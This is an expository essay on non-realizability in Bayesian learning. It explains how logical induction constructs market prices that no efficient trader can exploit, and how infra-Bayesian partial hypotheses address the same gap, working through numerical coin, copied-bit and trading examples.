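# Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism as answers to non-realizability

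## What goes wrong when no hypothesis is true

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are two mathematical theories of how a reasoner can learn about a world too large or complicated to model exactly. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, introduced logical induction in 2016. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism a few years later. Both theories respond to a weakness in Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence. Its main guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes the world.

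A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. For example, "the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 on every toss, independently" is a hypothesis because it fixes a probability for each possible sequence of tosses. Before seeing any data, the learner assigns each hypothesis a weight. These weights add up to one and are called the prior. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to one again, which gives the posterior. The learner's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the current weights.

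Realizability is the assumption that the true environment, the process that generates the observations, is one of the learner's hypotheses and has positive weight in the prior. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth". Non-realizability means that this assumption fails. Misspecification is any mismatch between the hypotheses and the true environment.

### What the Bayesian guarantee covers

Log loss is a common way to score a forecaster. If the forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, the loss is ln(1/p), which is near zero for confident correct forecasts and large for confident wrong ones. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of a stated benchmark. Under log loss, a learner's regret against a hypothesis is the learner's total loss minus the hypothesis's total loss.

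If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the Bayesian's total excess loss over it is at most ln(1/w), however long the data run. This is because the probability that the Bayesian gives to a whole sequence of data is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to it, so it is at least w times the probability under the true hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the factor w into an added loss of at most ln(1/w). A learner who gave the truth a weight of one in a thousand therefore loses at most 6.9 more, over all forecasts combined, than someone who knew the truth from the start.

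The proof does not assume that the hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, stress that the bound holds against every hypothesis in the class, on any data. Realizability matters because it ensures that one of those hypotheses is worth matching. It also allows a stronger result, the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that the learner's forecasts, including those about the distant future, converge to the true probabilities. Without realizability, the learner still keeps pace with its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may predict poorly.

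### Two wrong coins

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, a coin with heads probability 0.3 and a coin with heads probability 0.7, and gives each a weight of one half. The coin on the table is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.3, and each tail divides them by the same number, so

log posterior odds = (heads − tails) × ln(0.7/0.3) = (heads − tails) × 0.847.

For a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails after 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 100. The log odds are therefore typically about 85 in one direction or the other, which means odds of more than 10^36 to one in favour of a coin that isn't the one being tossed. In about 96 runs out of 100, the learner would have at least 99% of its belief on a single coin. The difference between heads and tails is a random walk that, with probability one, returns to zero infinitely often, so the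 learner keeps switching between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other.

The Bayesian learner's first forecast, before any data, was the average of 0.3 and 0.7, which is exactly right, but learning made its forecasts worse. Forecasting with either coin's bias gives an expected log loss of 0.780 per toss, against 0.693 for the fair coin. Over 10,000 tosses, the learner's total loss is about 840 higher than that of a forecaster who always says 0.5. The guarantee still holds, because the learner's total loss is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, above that of the better of its two coins.

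*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) contains the same example with coins of 0.2 and 0.8, and treats it as a mild case because it depends on a tie. The two coins are equally far from the fair one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when the data come from another. Without a tie, the belief settles. If the real coin has heads probability 0.52, the log odds after 10,000 tosses average about 339 in favour of the 0.7 coin. In general, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth in this sense. Berk proved this in 1966, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) covers the theorem, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends it to much larger classes. This is some comfort, but the learner in the example still becomes permanently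 sure of a coin that is off by 0.18.

An obvious repair is to add more coins. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on infra-Bayesianism, considers the case where every possible bias is a hypothesis, all equally likely at the start. The forecast for heads is then Laplace's rule of succession, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). If the tosses in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the forecast converges to one half, which misses the pattern but is the best any coin can do. Suppose instead that the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the rule gives probability close to 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. The forecast swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and each swing takes twice as long as the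 last.

Results like Berk's do not apply here because the tosses are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. Theorems exist for some dependent data, but they tend to require ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the process settles into a stable long-run distribution. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy called this a very strong assumption that realistic environments do not meet. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible problems besides oscillation: miscalibrated probabilities, badly wrong estimates of averages and of hidden quantities, and mistakes about what causes what.

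### Why the true hypothesis is missing

A learner that is part of the world it studies cannot avoid the problem in the coin examples by choosing a better class of hypotheses, at least on ordinary assumptions about computation. An exact model of the world would have to contain an exact model of the learner, which would be as big as the learner and leave no room to store anything else. Kosoy (2017) puts this in computational terms in *Forecasting using incomplete models*: a forecaster that works with a class of hypotheses is always more complex than any hypothesis in the class. A world that contains the forecaster is at least as complex as the forecaster, so it is not in the class. There is also a logical obstacle, because a learner that could read an exact prediction of its own next action could do the opposite and make the prediction false.

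A bigger learner still has this problem, because the world that contains it grows as well. *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper on continual learning, builds its problem setting on this observation. In that setting, being inside the environment limits the agent regardless of its capacity.

Self-reference alone does not rule out realizability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the learner, and the learner's prior still gives the true environment positive weight. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and that answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. However, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the agents need unlimited processing power, which a reasoner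 smaller than its world does not have.

A commenter on the introductory essay raised a different doubt, asking why learning should require the ability to simulate the truth. Suppose a learner knows that some function reports either the size of the largest clique in a graph (the largest set of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (the largest set with no two joined). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function reports with a single query. Given a graph of n points all joined to one another, the function returns n if it reports clique size and 1 if it reports independent set size. The example is sound, and it shows that being too complex to simulate does not always make something impossible to learn. Someone replied that this is true but mostly immaterial, because nobody can expect to write down a class of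 hypotheses that is feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the physical world, though it is a judgement about plausibility and not a theorem.

Mathematics provides a clearer example. It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich set of axioms. A computable prior over mathematical claims therefore contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that conditioning such a prior on one proved theorem after another makes its probabilities oscillate wildly, much as in the two-coin example. Logical induction began as a response to this problem.

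### Partial hypotheses

Kosoy's 2017 paper separates three settings by what they assume about the truth. In the realizable setting, the truth is in the learner's hypothesis class, and the forecasts converge to the ideal ones. In the unrealizable setting, the data can be anything, and the learner only has to do about as well as each hypothesis in the class. Kosoy notes that guarantees of this second kind usually cover only short-term forecasts, whereas a Bayesian who has found the truth can forecast arbitrarily far ahead. In the third setting, which is intermediate, the truth can be arbitrarily complex but satisfies some partial hypothesis, which fixes certain features of the environment and leaves the rest open.

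The standard example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it:

00 11 11 00 11 00 00 11 …

The first bit of each pair is arbitrary and may follow no rule that a computer program could carry out. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives an early statement of the puzzle and remarks that every child would quickly spot the copying, even though the other bits are incomputable. The partial hypothesis "second bits copy first bits" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that make every copy certain, whatever they do with the first bits. Kosoy takes such sets to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member. Partial hypotheses can also be looser. One of Kosoy's examples, for observations with three possible values, requires only that each value have probability at least 0.1 every time, which covers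 any process seen through a sensor that outputs pure noise 30% of the time. Several partial hypotheses can be true of the same environment.

Filling the gap in the copying rule with fair coin flips makes it an ordinary hypothesis, but it also adds a specific prediction about the free bits. The learner's predictions can suffer when that addition is wrong. Suppose 95% of the free bits are ones, and under a rival hypothesis all bits are independent, each with a 0.9 chance of being one. For each pair, the copying hypothesis has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on the free bit and zero on the copy. The rival's average loss is 0.430 over both bits. After 100 pairs the rival is ahead by about 26 in log odds, and the learner has all but discarded a rule that never failed. If the next free bit is a zero, the learner gives a probability of only about 0.1 to its copy being zero, although the rule makes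 this certain.

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why a mixture over all the distributions in the set wouldn't work instead. Kosoy answered that any mixture is itself a single distribution, so it makes concrete predictions about the bits one meant to leave open. One can fix the example above by adding a version of each rival that also copies, but every further rule of this sort doubles the size of the class.

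A Bayesian method can learn the copied bits even when no hypothesis in its class is true. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method whose class covers all computable hypotheses, with more weight on those with shorter programs. Its classical guarantee requires the true distribution to be computable, so it doesn't cover the copied-bits sequence. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the method's forecasts of the copied bits converge to certainty if its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to one. The raw probabilities leave some room for the sequence to stop, and without the rescaling convergence can fail. Their convergence proof relies on a result that they cite only as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version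 of that result, and they give their own proof, with convergence rates. When a program of k bits computes the whole sequence, the errors sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. When only a pattern within the sequence is computable, the sum of the squared errors is still finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, and for some patterns the plain sum of the errors has no bound.

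So a large enough Bayesian does learn the pattern, though more slowly than it would learn a fully computable sequence. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a reasoner smaller than its world cannot run it.

Logical induction makes no assumption about a true distribution, as adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*. It sets prices on logical sentences, read as probabilities, so that no efficient trader can make unbounded profit while its possible losses stay bounded. Infra-Bayesianism allows partial hypotheses, chooses actions by the worst case those hypotheses leave open, and aims to bound the agent's regret whenever one of them is true.

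## How a logical inductor sets prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable claims. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. That claim then follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet, which is to set prices on mathematical claims that no efficient betting strategy can exploit.

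The logical induction criterion relaxes the requirement behind an old argument for the laws of probability. The argument is that a reasoner who breaks those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, note that avoiding every Dutch book is too much to ask. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner lacks can construct one, so only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs is safe. Their criterion considers only betting strategies that a computer can produce quickly, and it lets the reasoner lose a finite amount to any of them.

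### The market and the criterion

A market here is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each of which gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner behind the market must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

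A deductive process supplies the proved sentences as a computable sequence of finite sets, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the logical rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not", so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both φ and ψ are. Plausibility is a much weaker condition than logical consistency. A world in which the same digit of π is both a 6 and a 7 stays plausible until the deductive process produces theorems that rule it out. The advantage of the weaker condition is that a computer can check it for any finite list of sentences.

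A trading strategy for day n lists some sentences and the number of shares to buy in each, with negative numbers for sales. Each number is given by a formula that can refer to any price from day 1 to day n. The formulas can use fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal of the larger of 1 and a quantity. For example, a strategy might buy φ and sell "not not φ" in proportion to the difference in their prices. If φ costs 60 cents and "not not φ" costs 70, it buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of the second. It keeps the one-cent difference because the two pay the same in every plausible world.

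A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one per day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would produce a weaker but faster reasoner.

To define exploitation, write Tᵢ(φ) for the number of shares of φ the trader buys on day i, Pᵢ(φ) for the price that day, and W(φ) for 1 or 0 according to whether φ is true in world W. The trader's net worth on day n in world W is

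Vₙ(W) = Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

summed over all sentences and all days i up to n. The trader exploits the market if the numbers Vₙ(W), over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is then:

A market is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 11, then on day 10 the trader holds ten shares that cost $5, and its net worth is $5 in plausible worlds where the sentence is true and −$5 in those where it is false. From day 11 onwards the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without limit and never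 falls below −$5. If the deductive process never settled the sentence, the trader's possible losses would also grow without limit, and it would not exploit the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose the deductive process lists "φ or ψ" but never φ or ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together, but they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

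### Why strategies must be continuous

The formulas available to a trader are all continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly. This excludes simple rules such as "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one". The restriction matters because a trader's order can depend on today's prices, and the algorithm sets those prices based on what the traders would order.

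With the simple rule, this circle may have no solution, because the trader can gain at any price. Below 50 cents, the trader buys and gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true. At 50 cents or above, it sells and gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false.

For some sentences, this gain is certain. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express such sentences because the prices are computable. If the price is below 50 cents, the rule buys χ, which is true. Otherwise, the rule sells χ, which is false. A trader could make this bet, wait for the deductive process to settle χ, and repeat it with a similar sentence about a later day. It would gain at least 50 cents each time and never risk more than 50 cents at once. If the definition allowed such traders, no market could meet the criterion.

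Garrabrant and colleagues replace sharp thresholds with sloping ones. For a small width δ, a smoothed version of "buy below 50 cents" orders

min(1, max(0, (0.5 − p)/δ))

shares at price p. With δ = 0.02, that means a whole share at 48 cents or less, half a share at 49 cents, and nothing at 50 cents or more. A matching rule for sales starts at nothing at 50 cents and reaches a whole share at 52. A trader that combines the two places no order at exactly 50 cents, so there is now a price at which it gains nothing.

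The smoothed buyer still never buys at or above its threshold, and δ can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, meaning that there is always some change in price too small for a trader to act on.

### Building the trading firm

The proof that logical inductors exist gives an algorithm for computing one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single trader, called the trading firm, and then finds prices at which the firm can make almost no profit.

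The algorithm first needs a list of the efficient traders. No general method can determine whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. For the kth pair, it runs the program on input n and stops it after the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, trader k uses that strategy on day n. Otherwise, trader k makes no trades that day. Every trader on this list is efficient, and every efficient trader appears on it at least once. Trader k also makes no trades before day k, so the algorithm has to consider only the first n traders on day n.

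Adding these traders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Even a strategy that always profits in the end can take unlimited risks along the way. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. Each round makes money, but the amount the trader could lose before selling grows every time.

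The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the amount the trader has left is b plus its net worth so far. If today's order could lose more than that in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the whole order until it can't. For example, if a trader has 60 cents left and its order could lose $1.20, the algorithm halves the order. The algorithm also blocks all of a trader's later orders if its orders before shrinking would ever have taken its net worth to −b or lower in a world plausible at the time.

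A capped trader can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the original trader would never have lost that much, the cap changes nothing. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some whole-dollar budget exceeds them, and the version capped at that budget also exploits the market. The cap shrinks orders using only operations that strategies are allowed, so a capped trader's orders remain continuous in today's prices.

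The algorithm has no way of knowing how large a budget a trader needs, so it uses all of them. The trading firm's order is

Fₙ = Σ 2^−(k+b) × (trader k's order with a budget of b dollars),

summed over k = 1, 2, 3, … and b = 1, 2, 3, …. The firm's largest possible loss is the sum of b × 2^−(k+b), which is $2. Although the sum has infinitely many terms, the algorithm can compute it, because above a certain size the budget makes no difference to trader k's order on day n. All the larger budgets then give the same order, and the algorithm only has to add up their weights.

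### Finding the prices

Given the firm's strategy for day n, the algorithm looks for prices that leave it with almost nothing to gain. Consider a rule that takes a proposed price for each sentence the firm trades, adds the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ the firm would buy)).

Adding a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit looks odd, raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. If the firm trades m sentences, the possible prices form an m-dimensional cube, and the rule maps the cube continuously into itself. Any such map leaves at least one point unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. With a single sentence, this reduces to the fact that a continuous curve cannot get from above zero to below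 zero without crossing zero.

At a fixed point, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys shares of it at exactly $1, or sells them at exactly $0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the firm makes no profit on the day's trades in any world.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational price lists until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. Continuity guarantees that one exists near the fixed point. The check covers every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades, and the number of assignments doubles with each sentence, which is one reason nobody would run the algorithm in practice.

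This step does not use the deductive process, and the 2^−n limit holds even in worlds that contradict proved theorems. Proofs affect the algorithm's prices only through the budgets. When the deductive process lists a theorem, some worlds stop being plausible, which changes how much each trader has left to bet.

### One day with two traders

In a simplified example, the market has one sentence, φ, and two traders, A and B. Each trader has a single budget of $1, and the firm gives A a weight of 1/2 and B a weight of 1/4. On day 10, the deductive process has not settled φ, so φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

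At price p, trader A buys 0.8 − p shares, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader B sells 2 × (p − 0.3) shares, so it sells above 30 cents and buys below. A has not traded before. B has lost 84 cents on earlier bets, all settled, and has 16 cents left.

| Proposed price | A buys | B would sell | B sells within its budget | Firm's net order | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.07 | 0.57 |
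| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.62 |

At 60 cents, B would sell 0.6 shares and lose 40 cents on each if φ were true, a total of 24 cents. B has only 16 cents, so the algorithm cuts its order to two thirds, or 0.4 shares. The firm's net order is then half of A's 0.2 shares minus a quarter of B's 0.4, which is zero, so 60 cents is the fixed point.

The gains and losses cancel as well. If φ is true, A gains 8 cents and B loses 16, or 4 cents each after weighting. If φ is false, A loses 12 cents and B gains 24, or 6 cents each after weighting. If B still had its full dollar, the fixed point would be 55 cents, so B's earlier losses have moved the price 5 cents towards A's view.

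The algorithm would accept any price between about 0.597 and 0.602, because the firm's possible gain there is below the day's limit of 2^−10 dollars, or about a tenth of a cent. The limit applies to the firm's total gain, so it allows the firm in the example to sell about 0.0015 shares at a price of 0.602. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017), a short exposition of the construction, therefore overstates the restriction when it says that the firm buys only at prices within 2^−n of $1 and sells only at prices within 2^−n of zero.

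This version of B cannot trade after day 10 because its original order would have taken its net worth to −$1.08 in the worlds where φ is true. It is excluded permanently, even if φ turns out to be false. In the full algorithm, versions of B with larger budgets would keep trading with smaller weights. In this example only A is left, so the price on day 11 would be 80 cents, even if the deductive process had just proved φ. The full algorithm brings the price of a proved sentence to $1 because its list includes traders that buy proved sentences whenever they cost less.

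### Why no single trader can exploit the market

The proof compares an upper limit on the firm's gains with a lower limit set by each of its members. On day i, the firm gains at most 2^−i dollars in any world. Adding up the days, its net worth is always below

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The firm therefore does not exploit the market.

Now suppose that some efficient trader does. It is on the list, say as trader k. Keeping it out of the market until day k changes its net worth by a bounded amount, so it still exploits the market, and so does its capped version for some budget b. Let G be that version's net worth on some day in some plausible world. The firm holds 2^−(k+b) of this position, and the rest of the firm can have lost at most $2, so

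firm's net worth ≥ 2^−(k+b) × G − 2.

If an efficient trader exploited the market, its G would have no upper limit, and so neither would the firm's net worth. But the firm's net worth never reaches $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The same inequality limits each capped trader's gain, G. Since the firm's net worth is below 1, G is below 3 × 2^(k+b). With a $1 budget, trader 10 can gain less than $6,144. For trader 50, the limit is about $6.8 quadrillion, so the guarantee constrains prices very little until a trader has had very many opportunities to profit from them.

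A capped trader with weight w in the firm can gain at most 3/w dollars. This limit resembles the Bayesian bound of ln(1/w) on excess log loss. In both cases, the mixture contains a fixed share of each member, so no member can do much better than the mixture.

### Where a correct trader would matter

A realizability assumption for traders would be that some trader on the list is right about the sentences, meaning that its net worth keeps growing in the true world. The proof would use this assumption at the inequality between the firm and trader k. If trader k's gains were unlimited in the true world, the firm's would be too.

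The proof uses the inequality in the opposite direction, deriving an upper limit on every trader's gains from an upper limit on the firm's. This is valid whether trader k is right, wrong or never trades. The other steps don't depend on a correct trader either. The fixed point exists because the firm's orders are continuous, and at those prices the firm gains almost nothing in any world, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify the true world. The budgets limit losses in every plausible world, and the weights add up to one whatever the traders do.

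Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem covers every computable deductive process. Its proof also assumes that the algorithm can list the traders and that their orders vary continuously with prices.

Conclusions drawn from the criterion do depend on correct traders. To show that a logical inductor's prices avoid a particular error, one describes an efficient trader that would exploit the market if the error persisted. That trader has to be right about the sentences it trades, but unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, it can ignore everything else. If no efficient trader could profit from an error, the criterion allows the error to continue.

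### Unexploitable prices as markets

The algorithm produces one logical inductor, but other methods of setting prices might also meet the criterion. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that the prices set by any method that does are also the prices of some market that includes every efficient trader.

For a single trader with a capped budget, we can add a second trader that always takes the other side of its trades. Every purchase then has a matching sale, so the market clears at the given prices. The second trader loses whatever the first gains, so a finite budget can cover its losses only if the first trader cannot exploit the prices. In that case, the first trader's gains have an upper limit, and the second trader needs only a budget larger than that limit. The budget rule guarantees that this limit exists. If the cap never binds, the capped trader makes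 the same trades as the original, which cannot exploit the prices. Otherwise, the capped trader stops trading after finitely many days and its gains stop growing.

Wentworth extends this to all efficient traders at once by having the second trader take the other side of their combined orders. He states that the combined gains have an upper limit as long as the traders' total budget is finite. This doesn't follow, because a finite total budget limits the traders' combined losses but not their combined gains. If trader k can gain up to 4^k dollars and has weight 2^−k, each trader's gain is finite, but the weighted gains grow without limit as k increases.

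The argument works if one chooses the weights after seeing the prices. If Gₖ is the most that capped trader k can ever gain, a weight of 2^−k/(1 + Gₖ) keeps the combined gains below $1. Wentworth does not specify the budgets, so the conclusion still holds with these weights, although they may not be computable.

It is also unclear what it means for a market to produce a set of prices. If one trader exactly mirrors the others, their orders balance at any prices, not only the given ones. Adding another trader that buys whenever a price is below its given value and sells whenever it is above leaves the given prices as the only ones at which orders balance. This trader never trades at those prices, so it needs no money.

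A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that in the original construction, no trader takes the other side of the firm's trades. The market maker, which is the reasoner itself, absorbs any imbalance in the orders, and the 2^−n limits keep its total losses below $1.

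## What unexploitable prices guarantee and what they leave open

The properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors hold for any prices that meet the criterion, whatever method produces them. Each proof describes an efficient trader that would exploit prices lacking the property. The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out every world that contradicts them.

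### One sentence over time

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, because a trader could exploit a price that didn't. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, for example, the trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing. Orders have to vary continuously with prices, so the trader in the proof buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. It still gains at least 10 cents per swing and never risks more than 45 cents.

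Convergence rules out the wild oscillation that Demski and Garrabrant report for ordinary computable priors.

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. A 1964 result by Haim Gaifman reduces this to three conditions: theorems have price $1, refutable sentences have price $0, and if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. If a condition failed, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and the deductive process had established the relevant fact, and then make the same bet every day. For example, if φ cost 30 cents, ψ cost 40 and "φ or ψ" cost 65, the trader would buy "φ or ψ" and sell φ and ψ separately. It would keep the 5-cent difference each time, because the payoffs cancel in every plausible world.

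It is easy to end up right about every theorem. A reasoner can do so by pricing every sentence at $0 until it finds a proof, and at $1 from then on. A logical inductor differs from this reasoner because its prices become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

### Patterns across many sentences

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. The price of φₙ on day n then converges to $1, even if the deductive process doesn't prove φₙ until day 2ⁿ or far later.

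Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on a given input n proves the claim for that input, but may take an enormous time. Writing the claim down takes almost no time, so for all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth claim a high price by day n, long before the run ends. Pairing the nth sentence, φₙ, with day n is arbitrary, because the same theorem applies to the sequence φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …, so the price of the n²th sentence on day n also converges to $1.

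The trader used to prove this theorem buys a share of φₙ when it costs less than 1 − ε dollars, waits for the deductive process to settle it, and then looks for the next sentence below that price. Each completed bet gains at least ε, and the trader never has more than one unsettled share. Checking whether a share has settled could take too long for an efficient trader, so it spends a limited number of steps on this each day. It may notice a settlement late, but it never wrongly concludes that one has happened.

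A similar trader gives a result about frequencies. Some rules pick out infinitely many days using formulas in the prices so far. If, for every such rule, the sentences on the days it picks out are true with long-run frequency p, then the price of φₙ on day n converges to p. A logical inductor therefore prices "this digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for digits too distant to compute in time, provided that no such rule picks out digits among which the long-run frequency of 7s differs from one in ten.

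The unbiasedness theorems cover sequences with less regular frequencies. Let a rule give each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, computed from the prices so far, with the weights adding up to infinity. The bias up to day n is

Σ wᵢ × (price of φᵢ on day i − truth of φᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where each sum runs over the days up to n, and the truth is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. The theorem on recurring questions, where every φᵢ is one or the other, is that the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If it converges, it converges to zero.

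To see why, suppose that the bias stayed above some ε from a certain day on. A trader could sell one share in total, spread over a long run of sentences in proportion to their weights. If the run is long enough to outweigh everything before it, the average overpricing within the run is at least ε/2, so the trader gains at least ε/2 dollars once all the sentences have settled. It waits for each run to settle before starting a new, longer one, so it never risks more than $1.

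This argument fails if the bias keeps changing sign, because a run may end at the wrong moment. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a sequence. The first sentence says that a very distant digit of π is even, the next 10 all say that a second one is, the next 100 that a third one is, and so on. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but after a long block of true sentences the bias is far below zero. The doubling runs of heads and tails that make Laplace's rule of succession give misleading predictions are easier to predict, because a quick calculation shows which side comes next.

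Under a stronger theorem, the bias converges to zero if the weighted sentences are far enough apart for a trader to work out each answer before the next bet. Such a trader can stake a small fraction of its current wealth each time, so it can lose no more than its starting wealth. If the bias kept returning to ε, the trader's wealth would grow without limit.

### Matching Solomonoff induction in the limit

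Solomonoff induction makes its forecasts from the universal semimeasure, M, which is defined using a universal computer that runs random bits as its program and can add to its output but never erase it. For a finite string of bits σ, M(σ) is the probability that the output begins with σ. M is only a semimeasure because the output may stop after σ, so the probabilities of the two possible continuations can sum to less than M(σ).

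To compare a logical inductor with M, add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and read bₙ as "the nth bit is 1". Let P∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence "the bits begin with σ". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every string σ.

This can be shown with a trader that has 2^−k dollars for each k = 1, 2, 3, … and spends each sum only on strings σ priced below 4^−k × M(σ). The trader can use estimates of M(σ), which a computer can approximate from below. If no constant C worked, the trader would eventually spend every sum. The shares bought with the kth sum would have an M-weighted average value of at least 2^k dollars, so they would be worth at least that much in some world. That world would always stay plausible because no axiom mentions the bits. The trader would spend at most $1 in total,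 but its possible gains would be unbounded.

This gives the limiting prices the same kind of guarantee that a Bayesian has against a hypothesis in its class. On any data, their total log loss is at most ln(1/C) above that of M. M has no such guarantee against the limiting prices, because no constant multiple of M exceeds P∞ everywhere. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all consistent, complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, whereas M gives it probability zero. If M gave it positive probability, a program using random bits could produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible.

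However, P∞ is not computable. A logical inductor's daily prices approach it, but the theorem gives no bound on log loss for the prices on any particular day.

### A trader for the copied bits

The criterion requires a computable deductive process, whereas the free bits in the copied-bits sequence may follow no computable rule. But the proof would still work if the bits arrived from outside, because on day n the algorithm that combines traders into a firm uses only what the process has revealed by then. Garrabrant and colleagues mention feeding in webcam images this way, but leave it for later work.

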